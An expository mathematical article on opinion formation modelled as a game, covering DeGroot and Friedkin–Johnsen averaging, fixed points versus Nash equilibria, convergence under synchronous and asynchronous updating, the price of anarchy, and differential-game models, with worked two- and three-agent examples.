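# Opinion formation as an infinite game: fixed points, Nash equilibria and agent-based simulation

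## What it means to treat opinion formation as an infinite game

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they learn the views of others. In its best-known model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, members of a group repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of one another's. John French had published much the same idea in 1956. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since built many variants, often without reading each other's work. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe a fragmented field with parallel models in separate vocabularies.

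An opinion in these models is a value on a scale. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) lists the common scales: yes or no for a referendum, five points from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the 0-to-10 scale of the European Social Survey and, in much of the theory, any number between 0 and 1. The agents are the people who hold the opinions, or the programs that represent them. An opinion profile is the list of all agents' opinions at one moment, and an update rule is the function that turns one profile into the next.

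One question about such a model is whether the profile ever stops changing. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, adds another. If each agent is penalized for disagreeing with others and for departing from its own convictions, does any agent still have a reason to change its opinion once the profile is at rest?

### A two-agent example

Take two agents, A and B. Each has an intrinsic opinion, a private starting view that never changes: 0 for A and 1 for B. Each also expresses an opinion, which can change. Write x for the opinion A expresses and y for the opinion B expresses. Their costs are

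A's cost = (x − 0)² + (x − y)²

B's cost = (y − 1)² + (y − x)²

The opening term in each line is the price of misrepresenting oneself, and the other term is the price of disagreement. A controls only x. Setting the derivative of A's cost to zero gives 2x + 2(x − y) = 0, so x = y/2. The same step for B gives y = (1 + x)/2. These are the agents' best responses: the opinions that give each the lowest cost while the other stays put. Together they make an update rule. If both agents start at their intrinsic opinions and revise at the same time, the run goes like this:

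| Round | A's opinion | B's opinion | Distance of each from its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 11/16 | 1/48 |

The opinions converge to (1/3, 2/3), and their distance from that point halves every round. They meet in round 1 and then move apart again, because an agent that agrees with the other still incurs a penalty for leaving its own initial opinion.

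The update rule leaves the profile (1/3, 2/3) unchanged, because half of 2/3 is 1/3 and half of 1 + 1/3 is 2/3. Such a profile is called a fixed point. A run converges if its opinions approach a fixed point. The opinions in the table approach (1/3, 2/3) but never reach it. Each is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so A never holds exactly 1/3.

The limit is also a Nash equilibrium, a profile in which every agent's opinion is a best response to the others. With B at 2/3, A's cost is 2/9 at its own limit and 2/9 + 2d² if it moves a distance d in either direction. The profiles leading to the limit are approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small specified amount by changing alone. At (3/8, 5/8), A's best response is 5/16, and switching to it would lower A's cost by only 1/128.

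An equilibrium need not be best for the group. At the equilibrium (1/3, 2/3), the two agents' combined loss is 4/9. It would fall to 2/5 at (2/5, 3/5), but each agent would then prefer to move back towards its own intrinsic opinion.

The example is the smallest case of a general model. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, start from an averaging rule that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed, in which each agent keeps a constant intrinsic opinion and averages it with its neighbours' expressed opinions. They observe that an agent following this rule minimises a quadratic cost like those above, with each disagreement term multiplied by an influence weight, which is how much the agent counts that neighbour's opinion. If A and B give each other weight w instead of 1, A settles at w/(1 + 2w). A weight of 10 brings A to 10/21, just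 short of the midpoint, and no finite weight produces full agreement.

### Fixed points and Nash equilibria

The best-response map takes a profile and returns the profile in which each agent plays its best response to what the others were doing. A fixed point of this map is a profile that it leaves unchanged, which means every agent is already playing its best response. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so in any game the map's fixed points are the Nash equilibria.

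John Nash defined equilibrium as a fixed point from the start. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) wrote that a profile Q counters a profile P when each player's choice in Q is a best reply to the other players' choices in P. An equilibrium point is a "self-countering" profile. Because a player may have several equally good replies, the map takes each profile to the set of profiles that counter it, and an equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set.

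Other update rules don't guarantee this. If A and B keep the costs above but both adopt the average of their two current opinions, they move from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2) and stay there. This is a fixed point of the averaging rule but not a Nash equilibrium of their game, because A's cost there is 1/4 and A could reduce it to 1/8 by moving to 1/4.

Many opinion models give agents update rules but no utilities to maximise. *A Survey on Nonstrategic Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2020) covers a large literature of this kind. Without payoffs, the question of whether a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium has no answer. It is always possible to give an agent the same payoff for every opinion, which makes every profile an equilibrium, but such a game doesn't explain why the agents stopped changing their opinions.

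Even with sensible payoffs, the match between fixed points and Nash equilibria can fail. In the 2024 paper *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents*, agents shift only towards a nearby better opinion. Every profile that no agent can improve by a small move is a fixed point of those dynamics, but the converse needs extra conditions. It could fail because a rule that follows the slope of a cost curve stops wherever the slope is zero, including at the top of a hill, where a small move would lower the cost.

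Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance*, give each agent two separate costs, one for disagreeing with neighbours and one for departing from a truth that everybody privately recognises. An agent changes its opinion only if neither cost goes up. A whole population can therefore stay in consensus on a falsehood, because the first agent to leave it would raise its own cost of disagreement. If the two costs are instead added together, with enough weight on the truth, that consensus is no longer an equilibrium.

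We also have to specify which game the equilibrium belongs to. In *Opinion formation models based on game theory*, Di Mare and Latora let randomly chosen pairs of agents play a small game in which each can keep its opinion, change it, or settle on one in between. In one version, the Nash equilibrium is for the two agents to compromise if their opinions are close and to keep their opinions otherwise. Each meeting ends in equilibrium, but the population's opinion profile keeps changing as more pairs meet.

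### Existence, uniqueness and arrival

Whether a fixed point exists, whether it is unique and whether the agents converge to it are separate questions that are often confused. For A and B, the equations x = y/2 and y = (1 + x)/2 have exactly one solution, and the agents approach it from any starting point because their distance to it halves each round.

If the two agents have no intrinsic opinions and each copies the other in every round, then starting from (0, 1) they swap to (1, 0), then back to (0, 1), and so on forever. Any profile in which they agree is a fixed point. If each agent's only cost is (x − y)², copying the other is also a best response, and every consensus is a Nash equilibrium. There are therefore infinitely many equilibria, but unless the agents start in agreement they never reach one, even though both respond optimally in every round.

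The trouble comes from agents moving simultaneously. In synchronous updating, all agents revise together, each responding to the previous round's profile. In asynchronous updating, only one agent, or a small subset, revises at each step. If A moves first from (0, 1), it copies B, giving (1, 1), where both stay. If B moves first, they end at (0, 0). The order of moves therefore determines both whether they reach an equilibrium and which one. For the earlier pair with intrinsic opinions, the order does not change where they converge. If A moves first and they alternate, their opinions go (1/2, 1), (1/2, 3/4), (3/8, 3/4), (3/8, 11/16), towards the same (1/3, 2/3).

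Two-step cycles also occur outside copying models. Grabisch and Rusinowska recount a theorem about a model of yes-or-no opinions in which each agent says yes when the weighted support around it reaches a threshold. If influence is symmetric and all agents update at the same time, the process always ends at a fixed point or in a cycle of length two.

Taking turns does not always help either. *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (Koglin, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who consider only opinions within a set distance of their own and adopt the opinion at a certain rank among them, such as the median or the largest. For any rule of this kind and any starting profile, some sequence of single moves leads to an equilibrium, but under certain ranking rules other sequences cycle forever. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, the system reaches equilibrium with probability one,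 but the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so the guarantee can be of no practical use.

### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a computer program that stores each agent's state separately, repeatedly applies the update rule to the agents, and records the resulting profile. Researchers use simulation when they cannot solve the equations by hand. According to Shirzadi and colleagues, a model has to specify a network of who is connected to whom, a starting profile, an update function, and whether updating is synchronous or asynchronous.

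The choice between synchronous and asynchronous updating can change a model's results, as the copying example shows. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) warns that the two kinds of run can differ greatly for the same class of model, even after allowing for the different lengths of their time steps. Synchronous code is simpler and takes less compute. Asynchronous updating helps suppress artificial oscillations, according to *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a study of simulated agents whose decisions come from a language model. Whether an oscillation is artificial depends on whether the people being modelled really revise their opinions all at once. Voters who read the same poll on the same morning come closer to that than friends who talk in pairs.

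### Three senses of "infinite"

Game theorists call a game infinite when it has infinitely many possible opinions, rounds or players. (James Carse's *Finite and Infinite Games* uses the phrase differently, for play whose purpose is to keep the play going.) Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that a game with finitely many players, each with finitely many options, always has an equilibrium if players may choose at random among their options. The theorem does not cover any of the three kinds of infinite game, and each kind raises a different problem.

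A continuum of opinions is the mildest kind of infinity, and the two-agent example already has it. Even so, a best response may not exist, or best responses may grow without bound. Suppose A, with opinion x, and B, with opinion y, each want to be one unit more extreme than the other, so that A aims for y + 1 and B for x + 1. If an opinion can be any real number, there is no equilibrium, since x would have to equal x + 2. If opinions are limited to the numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, both agents settle at 1. If 1 is then excluded, there is again no equilibrium, because however close to 1 an agent gets, it could always get closer.

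The general existence theorems rule out these cases by requiring that the set of opinions be closed and bounded and that costs have no jumps. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In *Social Power Games for Parallel Friedkin–Johnsen Models*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) analyse agents who spread a budget of stubbornness over several discussions and whose costs jump at some boundary points. They show that an equilibrium still exists, though it need not be unique. Computer simulations hide the problem because a machine stores only finitely many numbers. A simulation of the game without its endpoint would settle at the largest number below 1 that the machine can represent, which is an equilibrium the mathematical game does not have.

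In an infinite game, agents care about the whole future, so a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise, and the cost is a sum over endless rounds. Running an update rule forever is not enough to make a game infinite. A and B in the table above revise their opinions repeatedly, but each time they reply within a one-shot game and ignore later rounds. To keep the infinite sum finite, modellers usually shrink each later round's cost by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, define equilibrium with such a sum for the agents in their model that minimise a numerical cost, although in their simulations those agents use the short-sighted one-round reply.

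The difficulty with an infinite game is usually that it has too many equilibria. A and B would both be better off at (2/5, 3/5), where each has a cost of 1/5, than at (1/3, 2/3), where each has a cost of 2/9. Suppose each plans to stay at (2/5, 3/5) as long as the other does, and to go back to (1/3, 2/3) for good if the other ever deviates. Deviating lowers a player's cost by 1/50 once, then raises it by 1/45 in every later round. If the discount factor is at least 9/19, roughly 0.47, neither player gains by deviating, and the compromise that was unstable in the one-shot game becomes an equilibrium. The plan fails if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a deviation in that round, so both deviate then, which removes the threat from the round before, and so on back to the first round.

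The folk theorem generalises this idea. According to the forum post *fixed points in mortal population games*, repeated play can support any payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold them down to. The standard versions of the theorem also require that the payoffs be feasible and the players patient. Some long-horizon opinion games have only one equilibrium. In *A Differential Game Model of Opinion Dynamics* (2017), where agents choose whole trajectories of opinion over continuous time, this is true if any two agents give each other the same weight. As the horizon becomes infinite, each agent's opinion tends to a mixture of its own view and the network average.

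Infinitely many players can be arranged on an endless grid of neighbours. Grabisch and Rusinowska note that some studies instead assume one agent for each number between 0 and 1, for mathematical convenience. A single agent then usually has no effect on the population average, which often simplifies the analysis. But having infinitely many agents can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose an endless sequence of agents choose between opinions 0 and 1, and each prefers 1 if only finitely many agents hold 1, and 0 otherwise. If finitely many hold 1, everyone holding 0 wants to switch. If infinitely many do, everyone holding 1 wants to switch. There is no equilibrium even if agents randomise independently, because the probability that infinitely many hold 1 is then either zero or one. With a billion agents and the same preferences, it is an equilibrium for everyone to hold 1.

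## Averaging with fixed influence weights

In DeGroot's model, each agent divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, which may include itself. In every round it adopts the average of their opinions under those weights. Write wᵢⱼ for the influence weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights form a square table, or matrix, W, in which each row adds up to 1. If x(t) is the opinion profile in round t, the update rule is

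x(t + 1) = W x(t)

When everyone holds the same opinion, every average equals that opinion, so every consensus is a fixed point. A network is strongly connected if a chain of listening leads from each agent to every other, and such a network has no other fixed points. At any fixed point, an agent with the highest opinion holds an average of opinions that are no higher, so everyone that agent listens to must also hold the highest opinion. The same is true of everyone they listen to, and so on through the whole network.

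### Reaching consensus

The agents may still never reach a consensus. If A gives half its weight to B and half to C, while B and C listen only to A, the profile (0, 1, 1) moves to (1, 0, 0) and back again forever. Every loop of listening in this network has an even number of steps. If C listens to B instead of A, the network has a three-step loop, from A to C to B and back to A, as well as the two-step loop between A and B. A network is aperiodic when the lengths of its loops have no common factor greater than 1. A strongly connected network converges to a consensus from every starting profile exactly when it is aperiodic.

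The proof that aperiodicity is enough tracks the gap between the highest and lowest opinions. In a strongly connected, aperiodic network, there is a number of rounds k after which every agent's opinion is a weighted average of all the earlier opinions, with weight at least some δ > 0 on each. Let M be the highest opinion now and m the lowest. After k rounds, no opinion can exceed (1 − δ)M + δm, because at least δ of the weight is on the agent at m. Similarly, no opinion can be lower than (1 − δ)m + δM. The gap is therefore at most 1 − 2δ times its old size, and repeating the argument shows that it tends to zero. Since the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls, all opinions converge to one number.

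That number is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights are the agents' final influences. Write πⱼ for the influence of agent j. The influences add up to 1 and satisfy

πⱼ = π₁w₁ⱼ + π₂w₂ⱼ + … + πₙwₙⱼ

so an agent is influential if influential agents give it a lot of weight. These equations keep the average π₁x₁ + … + πₙxₙ constant from round to round, which means that the consensus must equal its starting value. In the aperiodic example, A and B each have an influence of 2/5 and C has 1/5, because only A listens to C, and only with half its weight.

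In *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Ghaderi and Srikant (2012) derive that an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours if all links run both ways and agents weight their neighbours equally. They also consider rings with an even number of agents, where opinions alternate between two values as in the first example. If every agent keeps a little weight on its own current opinion, the alternation dies out, and the consensus is the same whatever the size of that weight. The continuous-time version of DeGroot's model also reaches consensus on periodic networks, as Reynolds and Tudisco (2023) note in *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks*.

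Networks that are not strongly connected can end in permanent disagreement. A group is closed if its members listen only to one another. Two separate closed groups never affect each other, so each can settle on a different opinion. According to Shirzadi and colleagues, the whole population reaches consensus from any initial opinions if and only if there is exactly one closed, strongly connected group and it is aperiodic.

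How fast opinions converge depends heavily on the network. Ghaderi and Srikant compare a complete network, where everyone is everyone's neighbour, with a ring. The number of rounds needed to get close to consensus grows with the square of the population on the ring, but does not grow with the population in the complete network.

### Adding intrinsic opinions

Consensus is rare in real disputes, and Friedkin and Johnsen's model allows for lasting disagreement. Agent i has an intrinsic opinion sᵢ and a stubbornness θᵢ between 0 and 1, and updates by

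xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − θᵢ)(wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)) + θᵢsᵢ

If all the θᵢ are 0, this is DeGroot's rule. If the network is strongly connected and at least one agent is stubborn, every run converges, and *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the limit as x = Vs, where V = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹Θ, Θ is the diagonal matrix of stubbornness values θᵢ, and I is the identity matrix. The entries in each row of V are non-negative and sum to 1, so every final opinion is a weighted average of the intrinsic opinions in s.

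The intrinsic opinions of agents with no stubbornness have no weight in that average. Ghaderi and Srikant describe the weights by a random walk that starts at agent i and repeatedly steps to a random neighbour. At a stubborn agent, the walk may stop instead, with a probability that rises with that agent's stubbornness. The weight of agent j's intrinsic opinion in agent i's final opinion is the probability that the walk stops at j. For example, suppose five agents are in a line and only the two at the ends are stubborn, with intrinsic opinions 0 and 1. Each end agent gives its intrinsic opinion as much weight as its one neighbour's opinion. The final opinions are then 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, whatever the three in the middle believed at first.

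In *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023), a constant error distorts the average that each agent takes of others' opinions. Under plain averaging, these errors can accumulate and make the whole group's opinions drift without limit. If a single agent is stubborn, meaning that it keeps some weight on its initial opinion, and all the others listen to it directly or through a chain of agents, the opinions converge. The limit does not depend on how quickly anyone adjusts. Shirzadi and colleagues call agents oblivious if they are not stubborn and have no chain of listening to anyone who is. Oblivious agents follow DeGroot's rule among themselves, so their opinions can oscillate forever.

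Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2024) prove in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition* that if all agents' stubbornness declines towards zero at the same rate, the group reaches the same consensus as it would with no stubbornness, but more slowly. If the rates differ between agents, the final opinions may be different.

### The quadratic opinion game

For any number of agents, the cost that Bindel and colleagues attach to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule is

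cᵢ(z) = (zᵢ − sᵢ)² + wᵢ₁(zᵢ − z₁)² + … + wᵢₙ(zᵢ − zₙ)²

where z is the profile of expressed opinions. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so write dᵢ for the total weight that agent i gives to others. Setting the derivative with respect to zᵢ to zero, as for A and B in the previous section, gives the best response

zᵢ = (sᵢ + wᵢ₁z₁ + … + wᵢₙzₙ) / (1 + dᵢ)

This is the averaging rule with a stubbornness of 1/(1 + dᵢ). It is the agent's only best response because the cost curve is a parabola that opens upwards. This holds even if the neighbours randomise, so the game has no equilibria in which agents randomise.

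In a Nash equilibrium x, the condition holds for every agent at once. Together the conditions read (L + I)x = s, where L is the network's Laplacian matrix, with dᵢ in the i-th place on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ in row i, column j. This system has exactly one solution if the only v with (L + I)v = 0 is v = 0. Take such a v, and let vᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row i gives (1 + dᵢ)vᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₙvₙ. The right-hand side is at most dᵢ|vᵢ| in size, while the left-hand side has size (1 + dᵢ)|vᵢ|. Both can be true only if vᵢ = 0, and then all of v is zero. So the equilibrium exists and is unique:

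x = (L + I)⁻¹s

The argument works whether or not influence is mutual. It does require non-negative weights, which excludes contrarian agents, who prefer to differ from others.

A similar calculation shows that the agents converge to the equilibrium. Let eᵢ(t) be the distance between agent i's opinion in round t and its equilibrium opinion, with a minus sign if it is below. Subtracting the equilibrium condition from the averaging rule cancels sᵢ and leaves

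eᵢ(t + 1) = (wᵢ₁e₁(t) + … + wᵢₙeₙ(t)) / (1 + dᵢ)

If no agent is further than E from equilibrium before a round, agent i is no further than E × dᵢ/(1 + dᵢ) after it, where dᵢ is the total weight agent i gives to others. Let D be the largest of the dᵢ. Each round multiplies the largest distance from equilibrium by at most the contraction factor D/(1 + D), which is less than 1. The same holds for infinitely many agents if the dᵢ have a finite upper bound D.

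The proof also works when agents revise one at a time, in any order. After an agent revises, its distance is at most D/(1 + D) times the largest distance, and the other agents' distances are unchanged. Once every agent has revised, the largest distance is at most D/(1 + D) times its starting value.

This robustness is special to agents who each control only their own opinion. Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, analyse outside players who compete to steer a network and can influence the same agents. Their game has a unique Nash equilibrium at each step, and players who take turns to best-respond always reach it. If the players respond simultaneously, two players always reach it, but three or more may not.

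Convergence can also be guaranteed but very slow. Ghaderi and Srikant multiply the first term of agent i's cost by a number Kᵢ, which changes the factor to the largest dᵢ/(dᵢ + Kᵢ). If some agent has Kᵢ = 0, that factor is 1 and the proof above fails, although the run still converges in a connected network with at least one stubborn agent. With 100 agents who are all neighbours, one with Kᵢ = 1 and the rest with Kᵢ = 0, their lower bound implies that about 9,900 rounds are needed to reduce the distance from equilibrium by a factor of 2.7. The group quickly agrees on something and then drifts slowly towards the stubborn agent's view.

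### A path of three agents

Put three agents in a line, with intrinsic opinions 0, 1/2 and 1 and a weight of 1 on each link. The agents at the ends each have one neighbour, and the one in the middle has two. The equilibrium conditions are

x₁ = x₂/2, x₂ = (1/2 + x₁ + x₃)/3, x₃ = (1 + x₂)/2

and their solution is (1/4, 1/2, 3/4). Here D = 2, so the contraction factor is 2/3. If everybody starts by expressing 0 and they all move together, the run looks like this:

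| Round | Opinions | Largest distance from equilibrium | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0, 1/6, 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12, 1/3, 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/6, 7/18, 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 7/36, 4/9, 25/36 | 1/18 | 4/27 |

The run converges faster than guaranteed. From round 1 onwards, the distance falls to a third of its value every two rounds, a factor of about 0.58 per round.

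At the equilibrium each agent has a cost of 1/8, for a total of 3/8. The lowest possible total is 1/3, at (1/3, 1/2, 2/3). The agents at the ends don't move that far because they bear the full cost of leaving their intrinsic opinions but share the benefit with the middle agent.

### How much squares matter

The averaging rule depends on the cost squaring each disagreement. Suppose an agent has no intrinsic opinion and its cost for each disagreement is the distance raised to a power α. If α is less than 1, the total cost is concave between any two adjacent opinions, so its minimum is always at an opinion that someone holds. Agents then copy an opinion instead of averaging, and *Convergence and consensus analysis of a class of best-response opinion dynamics* (2025) constructs an example in which they never settle.

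Other departures from squared costs can still leave a unique equilibrium. Reynolds and Tudisco keep squared disagreement but make the pull of the intrinsic opinion nonlinear, so that agents with extreme opinions are more stubborn than others. The resulting costs need not be convex, so the usual uniqueness proof does not apply. They prove that if influence is mutual and opinions are positive numbers, there is a unique Nash equilibrium and the continuous-time dynamics converge to it.

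### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is (3/8)/(1/3) = 9/8 for the three-agent path and (4/9)/(2/5) = 10/9 for A and B. Bindel and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds 9/8 on an undirected network, where wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ for every pair.

On such a network L is symmetric, so any s is a sum of perpendicular patterns, called eigenvectors, that L only multiplies by a number. This number is the pattern's eigenvalue, μ, and for a Laplacian it is never negative. Since the equilibrium solves (L + I)x = s, it keeps a share 1/(1 + μ) of each pattern. The total cost counts each disagreement twice, once for each side, so the optimum y solves (2L + I)y = s and keeps only 1/(1 + 2μ). For a pattern of size 1, keeping a share k costs (1 − k)² in departures from intrinsic opinions and 2μk² in disagreement.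 This comes to

- μ(μ + 2)/(1 + μ)² at the equilibrium
- 2μ/(1 + 2μ) at the optimum

The ratio of the two is 1 + μ/(2(1 + μ)²), which is largest at μ = 1, where it equals 9/8. Because the patterns are perpendicular, their costs add, so the ratio of the totals cannot exceed the largest of the separate ratios.

The three-agent path attains the bound because its intrinsic opinions are the sum of a constant pattern (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which has μ = 0 and adds no cost, and the pattern (−1/2, 0, 1/2), which has μ = 1. Any undirected network with at least one link can also attain it, since multiplying all the weights by a suitable constant brings an eigenvalue to 1. The bound still holds if agents put different weights on their intrinsic opinions, or if some agents are news sources whose opinions never change.

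Directed networks have no such bound. Suppose n − 1 followers with intrinsic opinion 0 all listen to one leader with intrinsic opinion 1, who listens to nobody. In equilibrium the leader stays at 1 and each follower moves to 1/2, at a cost of 1/4 + 1/4, so the total cost is (n − 1)/2. If everyone held opinion 0, the total would be 1. With 100 followers the price of anarchy is therefore at least 50, and it grows without limit with the number of followers. The leader has no reason to move to 0, because its cost depends only on how far it is from its own intrinsic opinion.

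If the leader listens to one follower, with weight 1, the leader moves to 2/3 and the followers to 1/3. With 100 followers, this cuts the total from 50 to about 22, still far from the optimum of at most 1. Finding the best links to add is NP-hard in general, but Bindel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within a factor of 9/4 of the best result when links can be added anywhere.

The price of anarchy can grow even when no agent has a large direct audience. In a tree built by Bindel and colleagues, where each agent has only eight direct followers, it grows like the cube root of the population. But in an unweighted network where every agent listens to as many others as listen to it, the price of anarchy is at most one more than the largest number of agents anyone listens to. In a one-way circle, for example, it approaches 2 as the circle grows.

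The bound of 9/8 also depends on continuous opinions and quadratic costs. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) shows that the price of anarchy is unbounded when each agent must choose either 0 or 1. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Compromise in Opinion Formation* (Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2021) studies games in which each agent is influenced by the k others whose opinions are closest to its intrinsic opinion. An agent's cost is the largest distance from its expressed opinion to any of those k opinions or to its own intrinsic opinion. For every k, some of these games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Where such equilibria exist, the price of anarchy is exactly 3 for k = 1 and grows roughly in proportion to k for larger k.

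When links change along with opinions, some of the excess cost comes from the links. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the equilibrium with the optimum on a fixed network, to isolate the excess cost caused by uncoordinated opinions.

### Opinions on several linked topics

People's views on taxes and public spending are rarely independent. In *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2025) let each agent hold opinions on several topics, and let disagreement on one topic affect the cost of disagreement on another. They show that the worst-case price of anarchy is the same as for a single topic, which is 9/8 with squared costs.

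Their method, which extends earlier work by Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala, needs no eigenvalues. For a single topic with squared costs it fits in a paragraph. Let x be the equilibrium and y the optimum. At x each agent's marginal cost is zero. Multiply agent i's marginal cost by yᵢ − xᵢ and add up over all agents, which gives a sum of zero. Each intrinsic opinion contributes a term 2a(b − a), where a is the agent's distance from it at x and b the distance at y. Each link contributes a similar term, multiplied by its weight, with a and b the gaps between the two neighbours. For all numbers a and b,

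2a(b − a) ≤ (3/4)b² − (2/3)a²

a(b − a) ≤ (3/4)b² − (2/3)a²

because in both cases the right side minus the left side is a perfect square. Use the first inequality for intrinsic opinions and twice the second for links, since the total cost counts each link twice. Adding everything up gives 0 ≤ (3/4) × (cost of y) − (2/3) × (cost of x), so the cost of x is at most 9/8 of the cost of y.

The same steps work for other cost functions, with different numbers in place of 3/4 and 2/3. If cost grows as the distance to the power α, the worst case falls as α rises, from 9/8 at α = 2 to about 1.083 at α = 4, but it stays above 1 however steep the cost. Banihashem and colleagues prove that for any non-negative, smooth and convex cost function (one that never bends downwards), some network has a price of anarchy of at least 2/(e ln 2), about 1.061, or arbitrarily close to it. This bound was new even for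 one topic.

They also let agents form groups whose members minimise their joint cost, as friends might. The worst-case bounds stay the same, because a group behaves like one agent with a longer list of opinions. All these results require the two agents in each pair to have the same cost from their disagreement, so they don't cover the leader with many followers. Convergence is less certain with linked topics than with a single topic. When agents update simultaneously, Banihashem and colleagues guarantee convergence only after adjusting the network in a way that doesn't change the equilibrium.

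### Minimising a cost over time

The agents so far are short-sighted. In a differential game, agents instead choose a whole path of opinions over a period from time 0 to time T. Niazi, Özgüler and Yıldız (2017), in *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game*, give agent i a cost that accumulates at every moment and consists of

- half of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² for each neighbour j
- half of kᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)², where sᵢ is its opinion at time 0
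- half of the square of the speed at which its opinion is changing

The last term penalizes sudden changes of mind. The game is infinite in the sense that opinions and time are both continuous, although the period may be finite.

On an equilibrium path, the acceleration of agent i's opinion equals the marginal cost of its current position:

xᵢ″ = kᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ) + wᵢ₁(xᵢ − x₁) + … + wᵢₙ(xᵢ − xₙ)

The agent's opinion must also be at rest at time T, because changing it at the very end takes effort and leaves no time to benefit. The coefficients of the opinions on the right form a matrix Q = L + K, where K is the diagonal matrix of the stubbornness values kᵢ. Niazi and Özgüler (2017) prove in *From Individual Motives to Partial Consensus* that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium unless Q has a negative eigenvalue and T takes one of certain critical values. With a single issue, Q never has a negative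 eigenvalue, so there is always a unique equilibrium, whether or not influence is mutual.

If all n agents are neighbours and share the same weight w and stubbornness k, the average opinion stays constant. Each agent's distance from the average shrinks to a fraction

k/λ + (nw/λ) × cosh(√λ(T − t)) / cosh(√λT)

of its starting value at time t, where λ = k + nw and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2. The fraction starts at 1 and falls steadily, at a speed that increases with the size of the group. It never reaches zero in a finite period, even for agents with no stubbornness.

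With w = k = 1 again, A and B end at about 0.22 and 0.78 if the period is T = 1, and within about 0.0001 of 1/3 and 2/3 if T = 5. As T grows without limit, A's path becomes (1 − e^(−√3t))/3, which rises smoothly to 1/3. The short-sighted A reached the same opinion, but it jumped to 1/2 in the first round and then moved back. The far-sighted A never overshoots because its objective penalizes speed. In general the infinite-horizon limit is (L + K)⁻¹Ks, and when every kᵢ is 1 this is (L + I)⁻¹s, the equilibrium of the one-shot game. For followers of a single leader who listens to nobody, the limit is (ks + wm)/(k + w), where s is the follower's starting opinion and m the leader's. With equal weights this is halfway between the two, as it was for the short-sighted followers.

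Threats of punishment could sustain the lower-cost compromise (2/5, 3/5) in a repeated game, but A and B do not reach it here, even with an infinite horizon. Niazi and Özgüler's agents choose open-loop strategies, which are paths that depend only on time and the starting opinions. They commit to these paths at the start, so nobody can react if someone else deviates, and no threat is possible. The infinite horizon here is also a limit of finite games. Without discounting, A and B would each run up an infinite total cost in a game that lasted forever, since they never stop disagreeing.

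A Nash equilibrium may not exist when agents hold opinions on several linked issues. The weights are then matrices, and if Q has a negative eigenvalue −r², there is no Nash equilibrium when T is an odd multiple of π/(2r). Niazi and Özgüler give an example with two agents and two issues, in which one agent thinks the issues go together and the other thinks they conflict. In this example, there is no equilibrium when T is an odd multiple of about 3.66, and opinions on the equilibrium paths become extremely large when T is close to those values. An equilibrium always exists if each pair of agents gives each other the same weight matrix, or if everyone listens only to one leader.

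The one-shot game with the weights from their example still has exactly one equilibrium, because Q is invertible and each agent has a unique best response. But if the two agents are short-sighted and take turns best-responding, then from almost any starting profile their distance from the equilibrium eventually grows by a factor of about 2.3 with each exchange.

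## General theorems that guarantee an equilibrium

The quadratic opinion game has an equilibrium because each round of best responses shrinks the distance to it by a fixed factor. That proof does not work for most other cost functions, but game theorists have three more general ways to show that an equilibrium exists. The first requires continuous costs with a single valley, the second a potential function, and the third best responses that never fall when other agents' opinions rise. Unless otherwise stated, the equilibria below are pure, meaning that each agent picks one opinion with certainty.

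### Continuous and convex costs

L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. (A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points.) On the scale from 0 to 1, the graph of such a map starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, which is a fixed point. The theorem needs all three conditions on the set. The map from x to (1 + x)/2 has no fixed point if we exclude the opinion 1, because the scale is then no longer closed. The map from x to x + 1 has none on the whole number line, which is unbounded, and a quarter turn of a circle, which is not convex, moves every point.

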